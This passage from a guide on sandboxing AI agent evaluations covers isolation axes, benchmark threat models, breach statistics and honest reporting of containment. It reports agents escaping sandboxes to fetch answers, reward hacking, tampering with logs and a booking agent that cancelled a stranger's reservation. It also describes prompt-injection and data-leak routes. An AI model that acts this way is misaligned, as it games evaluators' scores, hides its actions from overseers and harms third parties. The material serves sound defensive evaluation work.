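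Such a calculation is weak because nobody knows *p*. In AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs included actions outside the permitted scope. If the share were similar here, a 1 in 25,000 chance would mean that only about one in 2,000 out-of-scope runs did serious harm. AISI narrowly avoided harm in several cases, so that assumption probably understates the risk of using containers. But AISI's runs involved particular models and were partly connected, so a team can't get a better estimate from them. It can instead work out how large *p* would have to be to change its choice, and ask whether it could confidently rule that out.

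Averaging losses also treats a small chance of a disaster the same as a small loss that is sure to happen. A team may reasonably refuse to risk destroying a stranger's records even when the expected loss is low, because the stranger has not agreed to the risk.

### AISI's three axes and who decides

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation is meant to prevent the model from escaping to or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet. The open-source tools that accompany the protocol cover different host isolation needs: a Docker plugin for getting started, a Kubernetes plugin for larger environments, and a plugin for Proxmox, a virtual-machine platform, for high-risk evaluations.

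Treating the axes separately keeps a team from mistaking a strong setting on one for strong isolation overall. A virtual machine with an open internet connection, as in AISI's July incident, has tight host isolation but loose network isolation. The axes also give a team more than one way to reduce a risk. For example, if an agent must browse the open web, the team can take away its shell.

AISI leaves the choice to case-by-case discussions between technical leads and the senior responsible owners accountable for the work. Its *Engineering Playbook*, released in June 2026, describes the wider evaluation infrastructure in five layers: Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. AISI summarises the Isolate layer as "matching containment to the risk of the work".

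Including someone accountable in the decision is a sensible safeguard, because a benchmark's author wants the tasks to work, and opening the network is often the quickest way to get them working. METR's platform has a similar check. It has two isolation levels, standard and strict, and a task can specify a higher level than its evaluation's but not a lower one.

### Three benchmarks, three answers

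Applying the steps to three benchmarks gives different results, although all three could use the same model.

| | Offline code repair | Research on the live web | Exploit development, refusals off |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect | The score; the host | The score; websites and their users; confidential details in queries | The score; the host, other runs and credentials; everyone outside |
| Within reach | The project's files | Any public page | Simulated targets and the sandbox's own software |
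| Capability and refusals | Strong programmer, refusals on | Strong researcher, refusals on | Strong attacker, refusals off |
| Rewards attack skills | No | No | Yes |
| Worst realistic consequence | A false score that people rely on | A leak of private data, or a message that misleads someone | A break-in at an outside organisation |
| Assumed agent | Gaming for the score, cooperative otherwise | Gaming for the score, hostile otherwise | Gaming for the score, hostile otherwise |
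| Tools | A shell | Search and page reading only | A shell and attack tools |
| Host | A container on a machine with nothing valuable on it | The same | A virtual machine on dedicated hardware |
| Network | None | Open for reading, without logins | None beyond the simulated targets |
| Test before the first run | Look for later commits; try to connect | Try to post, log in and open a known copy of the answers | Try to reach the internet, the host and another run |

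For offline code repair, the main danger is a false score. Cursor tested a stricter harness that removed the projects' history and blocked all network access except to package registries. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, this lowered the score by less than 1 point for Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for Composer 2.5 and 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Cursor uses the drop to estimate the effect of leaked answers, though some of it may come from losing legitimate help such as online documentation. Because the drop varied so much between models, the team should design for an agent that games the benchmark, even if its current model behaves well.

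Assuming that the agent is otherwise cooperative is acceptable only because it would gain little by escaping. On a laptop where a developer is logged in to her accounts, the same agent could reach those accounts and her employer's code. Running the benchmark on a rented machine that she deletes afterwards costs little and removes most of that risk.

Benchmarks that involve research on the live web are hard to isolate because the task requires the connection that creates the risk. A prompt injection in a web page could turn even a well-meaning agent against the user. For risks other than an invalid score, the team should therefore plan for a hostile agent and restrict its tools to keep the plan practical. METR's proxy offers a partial solution. For named sites, it permits only requests that fetch information, apart from those needed to copy code from a few code-hosting services. But the address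 of a fetch request can carry data out, and some sites perform an action when a visitor opens a link. Opening the whole internet removes the limit on request types. The team must choose between a list of sites, which makes the research less realistic, and an open connection, where it relies on the agent having no logins or real personal data to give away.

Running the benchmark on a saved archive of web pages would be safer and easier to repeat, but it would not measure how well an agent handles the current web. That might be acceptable for a benchmark about finding old facts.

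An exploit-development benchmark needs strong protection for both the score and the host. Even in a secure virtual machine, an agent can cheat if it can read a file containing the secret string. Isolating the scorer does not stop the agent from taking over the host's kernel. An agent that is only trying to raise its score may also leave the sandbox. CoSAI reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model, left an evaluation sandbox to fetch benchmark answers from GitHub instead of solving the task.

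*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software environments, shows how much these needs can differ within one benchmark. When an agent submits its work, the harness keeps only the files the task has declared, deletes the live environment, applies those files to clean copies in a new sandbox and then runs hidden checks. This protects the score well, but the agent's container tools rely on a background program with extensive privileges, and the paper states that the set-up is aimed at "accidental and opportunistic access". The scoring side also had an unrestricted internet connection while it built the agent's work, so instructions written by the agent could run there with more network access than the agent had. The set-up is defensible for the stated threat model, but a team testing hostile agents would have to change it.

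### Testing the boundary and reopening the decision

METR's platform does not yet run an automatic escape test before an evaluation, according to its network documentation. METR tells users to check before a sensitive run that the final settings allow only the intended destinations. It also recommends one small run before scaling up, since most conflicts with the strict level appear when the evaluation starts.

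As well as reading the settings, the team should try the forbidden actions from inside the sandbox: connect to a server it controls, open a file outside the workspace, contact another run and use any web search that the model's provider operates. The incidents at Irregular show that reading the settings isn't enough. *FDE-Bench* probes its isolation while the system is live. Before an evaluation, it also checks that the reference solutions still work, which reveals whether packages on the public registries have changed. CoSAI compares such checks to unit tests.

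The test results belong with the evaluation's records. According to Singh and colleagues, a claim of containment requires evidence that the relevant control was active during the run, so a test from last month isn't enough if someone has since changed the configuration.

Several events should send the team back to the start of the procedure:

- a new model, or a modified version of the old one;
- a decision to switch off refusals;
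- a longer time or token limit;
- a new tool, account or network destination;
- a move to another machine or provider;
- a newly published flaw in any component of the boundary;
- an alert that nobody can explain;
- a large increase in the number of runs.

The last is easy to overlook because the individual runs stay the same. In the worked example, expanding the campaign from 500 runs to 50,000 would raise the chance of serious harm from 2% to about 86%.

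### What isolation does to the measurement

Stronger isolation can make the score less accurate, and the team should weigh this loss of accuracy against the added protection. The clearest case is a task that needs the network. The team can usually download packages beforehand, but a benchmark of live research can't measure that skill if the agent has no web access. Cursor prefers to build evaluations from private code because the answers aren't public, so agents can keep the tools they would have in real work. Private tasks therefore need less isolation to protect the score, but they don't protect third parties from the agent.

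A restricted environment may also change the agent's behaviour if the agent recognises that it is being tested, and AISI's experiment with OpenClaw suggests that this is difficult to hide.

Memory, processors and time measurably affect benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration can move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), which summarises the study, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource configurations, and scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they could not solve with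 less.

A crash caused by a brief peak in memory use is weak evidence of an agent's ability, so preventing it makes the score more accurate. But an agent that passes only because it has ten times the memory has taken an easier test. Teams should therefore compare scores only if they used similar resources.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found a similar effect on the same benchmark. Removing the memory limits and the agent's time limit raised pass rates by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because a few tasks repeatedly ran out of time under the normal limits. Delays outside the agent's control also used up its time. Simultaneous runs shared the same network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task required, and the model's servers were sometimes slow to respond.

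Stronger sandboxes often fix the amount of memory in advance or start programs more slowly. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, found that the weakest agents mostly failed by running out of time, not by submitting wrong answers. A slower sandbox could therefore hurt some agents more than others and distort the ranking. The analysis also excluded about 27% of the original runs because the infrastructure had failed. If such failures are more common on demanding tasks, excluding those runs makes agents look better than they are.

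Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the final results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the length limit. A team that uses strong isolation should set its limits this way inside the sandbox it intends to use, because limits that work in a light container may be too tight in a virtual machine.

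Comparing total scores is a poor way to detect a small distortion. With 500 independent runs in each of two sandboxes and a pass rate near 40%, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so only a gap of about 6 points or more would stand out clearly from chance. Counting crashes, timeouts and missing features in each sandbox would reveal problems sooner.

### Should every capable agent count as hostile?

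CoSAI holds that "the right threat model for an AI agent is an insider threat", where an insider is anyone with access and skill, whatever their intentions. It argues that agents cross boundaries because the boundaries block their goals, and that developers train agents to be persistent. An evaluator can't reliably tell in advance which agent will do this, so the sandbox has to contain a model that tries to escape.

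The opposing view is that isolation should be proportionate to the risk. Anthropic argues this for products: as agents take on work that once required a person or a team, more is lost by not using them, so the engineering problem is to cap the damage an agent could do, or its "blast radius". On this reasoning, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defences improve. The argument also applies to evaluation, because a test that is too expensive or too restricted to run provides no information about the model.

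CoSAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than they appear. CoSAI's advice is proportionate in practice, since it recommends progressively stronger isolation for workloads that need it and regards the operating system's own sandboxing as a practical baseline for agents on developers' machines. Anthropic limits damage by controlling the environment, so its position doesn't depend on trusting the agent either.

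They differ most over a capable agent on a harmless task. CoSAI's argument is stronger there, because a harmless task is no evidence that the agent will leave its surroundings alone. But a benchmark may not need a virtual machine and a person watching if the host is disposable, the network is off and there are no credentials to steal, because a hostile agent could then do little damage even if it escaped the container.

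A team that thinks only about escape can also miss other risks. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that was supposed to book a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent used access that its user had legitimately given it, and the booking service never checked whose reservation it was changing. A sandbox that let the agent use the service would not have prevented this. When a benchmark includes a real account, the team has to control whether the agent can connect, what it may do there, and whose records it may act on.

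METR tells users to choose the strict level for any evaluation that can run there, and says that most tasks do so unchanged. This avoids much of the argument, because the team has to justify only weaker isolation and needs no theory of the agent's motives when the strict level takes almost no extra effort. Teams still face difficult judgements when a task needs an exception. An evaluation can allow a graphics processor or the whole internet at the strict level, but allowing the processor removes the kernel boundary from the container that uses it, and allowing the whole internet removes the limit on outside destinations.

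## What may an evaluation report claim about its isolation?

Most people who rely on a benchmark score never see the sandbox behind it, so they depend on the evaluator's report to learn what the isolation achieved. The evaluator can support only a limited claim, and its form depends on the kind of agent the team designed the isolation for.

### A conditional claim and a bounded claim

A validity fence supports a conditional claim:

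> If the agent did not try to bypass the stated limits and the listed components worked as configured, the listed paths did not affect the score.

For the leap-year task, the listed paths might be later commits, leftover files and the public web. The claim does not establish whether the agent tried to bypass the limits. If the agent did, the claim is still true, but readers can no longer use it to judge the score. The claim also does not cover paths missing from the list, such as a fix the model remembers from training.

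Containment supports a bounded claim:

> In the stated configuration, the boundary withstood the stated attacks by agents with the stated capability and budget, assuming the trusted base worked correctly.

Here "withstood" means that the evaluator detected no breach with the methods the report describes. The claim doesn't cover untried attacks, stronger agents, flaws in the trusted base, undetected breaches, or harm through a permitted connection, as in AISI's July incident. It also doesn't show that the score is valid. An evaluator who claims that the score withstands a gaming agent needs to state and bound that claim separately, based on attacks by agents instructed to cheat.

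Singh and colleagues propose a similar form for any claim based on a sandbox. The evaluator states that the system had a certain property in a given sandbox, under given assumptions and measurement procedures, on the tests actually run, and reports the uncertainty. Any conclusion about how the system will behave in deployment requires a further inference, which is justified only as far as the assumptions hold. They use the term "over-claiming" for going straight from the sandbox result to a conclusion about deployment without justifying that inference.

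A deployment claim should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs, and the same rule is useful for isolation. Suppose a team has excellent evidence that the network was closed but never checked whether the agent could open the file of reference solutions. The team may claim that the agent didn't fetch answers from the web, but not that it solved the tasks without seeing the answers.

### Which evidence supports which claim

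| Evidence | Use for a validity fence | Use for containment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Identifies the paths the team meant to close | Identifies the boundary and the trusted base | The settings may not have taken effect |
| Test that the network is closed | Supports the claim that no answers came from the web | Rules out an open connection, but not a flaw that could create one | Covers only the destinations and the moment tested |
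| Planted markers | Reveal access to answers | Reveal access to the host, credentials or other runs | An agent can read a marker without repeating it |
| Before-and-after comparison | Finds unplanned changes | Finds changes that the agent didn't hide | Misses reading, and changes that the agent reverses |
| Transcript review | Checks whether the agent kept to the limits | Finds attempted attacks | Needs complete and truthful transcripts |
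| Attack test | Optional if the team assumes a cooperative agent | Provides the main evidence | Covers only the attackers and budgets tested |

A configuration record should contain the settings in force during the run, which may differ from those the team wrote down. The record can include the isolation items from Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist, such as whether someone verified the scoring scripts before running them. Without a record, even experienced evaluators can misjudge how their set-up compares with others. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from transcripts those evaluators had published, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred setting.

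Tests of the boundary show whether the settings work. *RecreationWorld* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents rebuild an application by studying its running interface. Before the agent starts, the harness probes the file permissions from the agent's own restricted account. On Ubuntu, the benchmark's network filter applies only to that account, so a network test from an administrator's account would check the wrong rules. If an isolation check fails, the run is invalid and doesn't count against the model, which is right because a fault in the environment is no evidence about the agent's ability. The paper also reports a remaining risk on Android, where an agent could in principle recover the original application from the device.

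A failed connection is good evidence of isolation only if the same request succeeds from a machine that has access. Otherwise the server may have been down. Planted markers need a similar test, in which the team deliberately reads one and checks that the alarm goes off. A fake access key that raises an alarm when used catches more than a random string does, but it still misses an agent that reads the key without using it.

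Records of system events can capture some of what a comparison of files before and after a run misses, such as a file that the agent only read, or one it created and later deleted. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation framework, can record the programs, file accesses and network connections that each tool call triggers. Its scoring can then rely on these events as well as on the agent's description of what happened.

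Transcript review is the main evidence that the condition in the conditional claim is met. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators can't tell how an agent reached its result without reading the logs, though it doesn't consider log analysis sufficient by itself. The paper recommends adapting the search to its purpose. If the evaluator is looking for a rare and serious event, such as a deleted database, the search should miss as little as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, because people can check every hit by hand. An evaluator who wants to know how often something happens, or how it affects the score, has to control both misses and false alarms.

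The report should therefore include the share of known cases that the search missed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that automated searches vary in effectiveness and detect explicit signs of reward hacking better than subtle ones. In their worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. A keyword search for refusals found a few but missed others because models word their refusals differently.

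In an attack test, a model that refuses to attack provides no evidence about the boundary, so the evaluator has to report refusals separately from failed attempts. The evaluator also has to state which model attacked, its instructions, its budget and the number of attempts.

### Why logs that the agent can alter are weak evidence

A clean log is useful only if a breach would probably have left a trace in it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance of a breach. If the agent cannot edit the log and the log would record 90% of breaches, a clean log lowers the chance to about 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95)). If the agent can edit the log and would hide 95% of breaches, a clean log looks the same but lowers the chance only to about 4.8%.

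An entry that incriminates the agent is good evidence whether the log is kept inside or outside the sandbox, since an agent has little reason to invent one. A log inside the sandbox may be adequate for a validity fence, which assumes a cooperative agent that doesn't try to hide anything. The same log may be nearly worthless for containment, which assumes an adversarial agent that might hide its actions.

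Protecting a stored log solves only part of the problem. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes software for the supervised tests that the European Union's AI Act calls regulatory sandboxes. It requires an unchangeable audit trail, on the grounds that results count as evidence only if the authority can verify that nobody altered them between the test and the report. A checksum can reveal such changes, but it can't detect entries that were false from the start, like those at OpenAI. An evaluation report should therefore identify the component that writes the log and state whether the agent could have controlled it.

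### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a team completes 300 runs and detects no breach. Let *p* be the chance of a breach in one run. If the runs are independent and *p* is the same in each, the chance of seeing no breach is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is about 1%. For any large number of clean runs *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

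A bound of 1% gives only weak assurance. If the true rate were 1%, another 300 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one breach. In the earlier worked example, the chance of serious harm was 1 in 25,000 per run. A team would need about 75,000 harmless runs to support a figure that low by this method.

According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, common ways of analysing benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The 3/*n* rule relies on several such assumptions, including that the team would have noticed every breach. If the team's monitoring detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.

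The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. The 300 runs might be ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If a breach depends entirely on the task, for instance because one task has a faulty configuration, repeating a task adds no information. The team then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises to almost 10%.

The calculation also counts every run, whether or not the agent tried to break out. If it tried in 2% of 300 runs, it made about six attempts. If all six failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is 39%. Three hundred runs without an escape are therefore compatible with a very weak boundary, and 300 deliberate attacks would be much better evidence about its strength.

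Even a large number of attacks doesn't bound the risk from an agent that adapts. The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of a breach. But an agent that has found a way through the boundary can use it every time, so its success rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100%. The agent may also have had no reason to attack during the 300 runs because it could solve the tasks honestly. A harder or impossible task can give it a reason, even if the model and the sandbox stay the same.

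A more capable model isn't part of the sampled population. On SandboxEscapeBench, more attempts by the earlier models would have tightened the bound for those models, but not for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved scenarios that none of them had solved.

When agents share discoveries, their runs are no longer independent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents, running one after another, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw. If the agents are isolated from each other, the expected number of breaches is one. If the first to find the flaw leaves a message and every later agent uses it, the expected number is about 368. The team couldn't rely on a trial of 300 isolated runs to reveal the risk in either case, because the trial would have a 74% chance of finding no flaw.

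### Three overstated sentences and a template

Each sentence on the left could appear in a real report. An evaluator can support the versions on the right if they have done the work those versions describe. The numbers are invented.

| Overstated | Supportable |
|---|---|
| "The agent ran in a secure sandbox." | "Each run used a new virtual machine with no network interface. We told model M, with its refusals off, to escape. In 300 attempts of up to 10 million tokens each, we detected no escape. We relied on the hypervisor, the processor and our monitoring, and did not test attacks by human specialists or by groups of agents." |
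| "The agent had no internet access." | "The container had no network interface. Before every run, test connections from the agent's account to three outside servers failed, while the same connections from the host succeeded. None of the agent's tools ran outside the container, and the model provider's web search was off." |
| "The agent did not cheat, so the score reflects its ability." | "A language model searched all 500 transcripts for attempts to find answers or alter the scoring, and flagged none. In a trial it found 45 of 50 known attempts. The harness wrote the transcripts outside the container. The agent may still have remembered some fixes from training." |

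The first replacement is a bounded claim. From its numbers, a reader can calculate that the attacker's success rate per attempt was probably below 1%, if the attempts were independent. The second distinguishes the container's network from the agent's other routes to the web, while the phrase "no internet access" does not. The third gives the search's miss rate. The search detected 90% of the attempts in the trial and flagged none in 500 runs, so the upper bound on the share of runs with an attempt is 3/(500 × 0.9), or about 0.7%, provided that real attempts resemble those in the trial.

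A short disclosure could have the following items. The example is for the developer with 50 code-repair tasks and a validity fence.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The share of 50 known bugs that the agent can repair without seeing the published fix |
| Assumed agent | Cooperative; we did not design the sandbox to prevent escape |
| System tested | Names and versions of the model and harness; refusals on; two hours per run |
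| Boundary | A new container for each run, identified by image digest; no network; no credentials |
| Trusted base | Docker, the host's kernel, the harness and the agent's respect for written limits |
| Shared between runs | The account with the model provider |
| Checks | Network and file tests passed before all 500 runs; we compared files after each run |
| Attack tests | None |
| Transcript review | All 500 runs, by a language model that found 45 of 50 known attempts |
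| Breaches and effects on others | Two edits outside the project; neither affected a score or anyone else |
| Not covered | Fixes remembered from training; deliberate attacks on the container |
| Records | Run identifiers, settings and transcripts, kept for two years |

"Attack tests: None" is an acceptable entry for a validity fence. Colleagues can also see from it that they shouldn't reuse the container for a hostile agent.

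### What existing reporting standards require

OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* on May 29, 2026, less than two months before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The playbook's central recommendation is that outside evaluators' reports should state what claim the evaluation was designed to test and what evidence shows that the result is valid.

The proposals distinguish between claims about what a model can do at its best, claims about how well safeguards resist attack, and comparisons between models. Each needs a different set-up. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, while a claim about safeguards needs the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. Evaluators should also explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed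 the score. OpenAI gives METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 as an example of why this matters. The raw results implied that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that came from reward hacking.

OpenAI recommends reporting a model's score as a lower bound on its ability if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. Similarly, a containment test that ends while the attacker is still making progress gives only a lower bound on what that attacker could do to the sandbox.

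The list of details to disclose covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, and the validity checks. It has no separate item for the sandbox or its network, so an evaluator could address every item without reporting whether the environment was connected to the internet or whether agents shared a service. None of the three types of claim is about containment either. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because outside evaluators test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through its Codex software.

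Government guidance has a similar gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out good practice on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. But it excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to other documents, including a NIST draft, for sandbox configuration. That draft was open for comment until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

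The network also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code has no dedicated item for isolation, but evaluators still have a reason to describe theirs, because leaked answers damage internal validity, an artificial environment can damage external validity, and nobody can reproduce a run without knowing its settings.

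Academic proposals come closer to what a reader needs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that includes the environment's reset conditions, network access and credentials, and whether the evaluation affected other people or live resources. It would also have evaluators distinguish what the agent attempted, what it completed, what complied with the rules, and what someone else verified. A report could then show that the agent completed a task but broke a rule in the same run. The report template in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes a threat model with the attacker's capabilities, the exposed tools, and the sensitivity of the data. Neither list includes the trusted base, so an evaluator who follows either one should add it.

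*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, accepts a general statement about a whole suite of evaluations for some criteria. This saves repetition, but it would be risky for isolation because one task's custom configuration can turn network access back on. A suite-wide statement about isolation should come with a list of exceptions, preferably generated from the settings in effect.

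Publishing every detail of an isolation test can be unwise. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, favours openness by default but distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system. Following this approach, evaluators could publish the kinds of attack the boundary faced and how often they succeeded, but share the details of any unrepaired flaw only with those who can fix it. The guidance also calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which matters when a company reports on the security of its own sandbox.

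### A right to re-check old runs

Evaluators sometimes discover a fault in the environment months after publishing a result. Whether they can correct the result depends on what records they kept. According to CAISI, for example, SWE-bench's public repository held the logs of leaderboard submissions, so when users discovered that agents could read later commits, community members could assess the effect on published scores.

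Customers of a private testing firm usually have no such access. A commentary in SC Media, a security news outlet, argues that contracts should grant it. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had disclosed came from the same fault in one evaluation scenario. A fault found during one customer's test can therefore affect another's, but most contracts require the firm to report only problems in the customer's own engagement.

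The commentary proposes three changes:

- The firm should keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, the network policy in force, the permitted targets, the model's safeguards and an identifier for the stored evidence.
- It should notify every customer whose runs passed through a faulty component, whoever's test revealed the fault.
- A customer should be able to have the firm check which of its past runs used the faulty configuration.

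One objection is that long transcripts are expensive to store and may contain private data or details of attacks. Another is that customers would soon ignore the notices if a firm reported every minor bug. SC Media partly addresses these objections by limiting notification to material defects in components the customer's runs used, and by not requiring information about other customers. The settings also take up little space, so a firm could keep them even if it deleted most of a transcript after a year. They would identify the affected runs but not show what the agent did in them.

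Suppose a team reports 200 passes in 500 runs, or 40%, and later learns that 120 of the runs had an open internet connection. The transcripts show that the agent looked up answers in 15 of these runs, 12 of which passed. Another 10 runs, including 6 passes, have no usable transcript. Those 10 should get a verdict like BenchShield's "Inconclusive" rather than be presumed clean. If the team counts all 18 doubtful passes as failures, the score falls to 36.4%. This figure is cautious, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Repeating all 120 affected runs in a repaired environment would give a better estimate for about a quarter of the original cost. Without a record of each run's settings, the team would have to repeat all 500 or withdraw the result.

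For public benchmarks, where readers have no contract with the evaluator, Kirgis and colleagues propose a shared register of known threats to each benchmark's credibility. They also want developers to release the logs behind published scores, with controlled access where the contents are sensitive. Readers could learn from the register that a fault exists, and independent evaluators could use the logs to check whether it affected a particular score.
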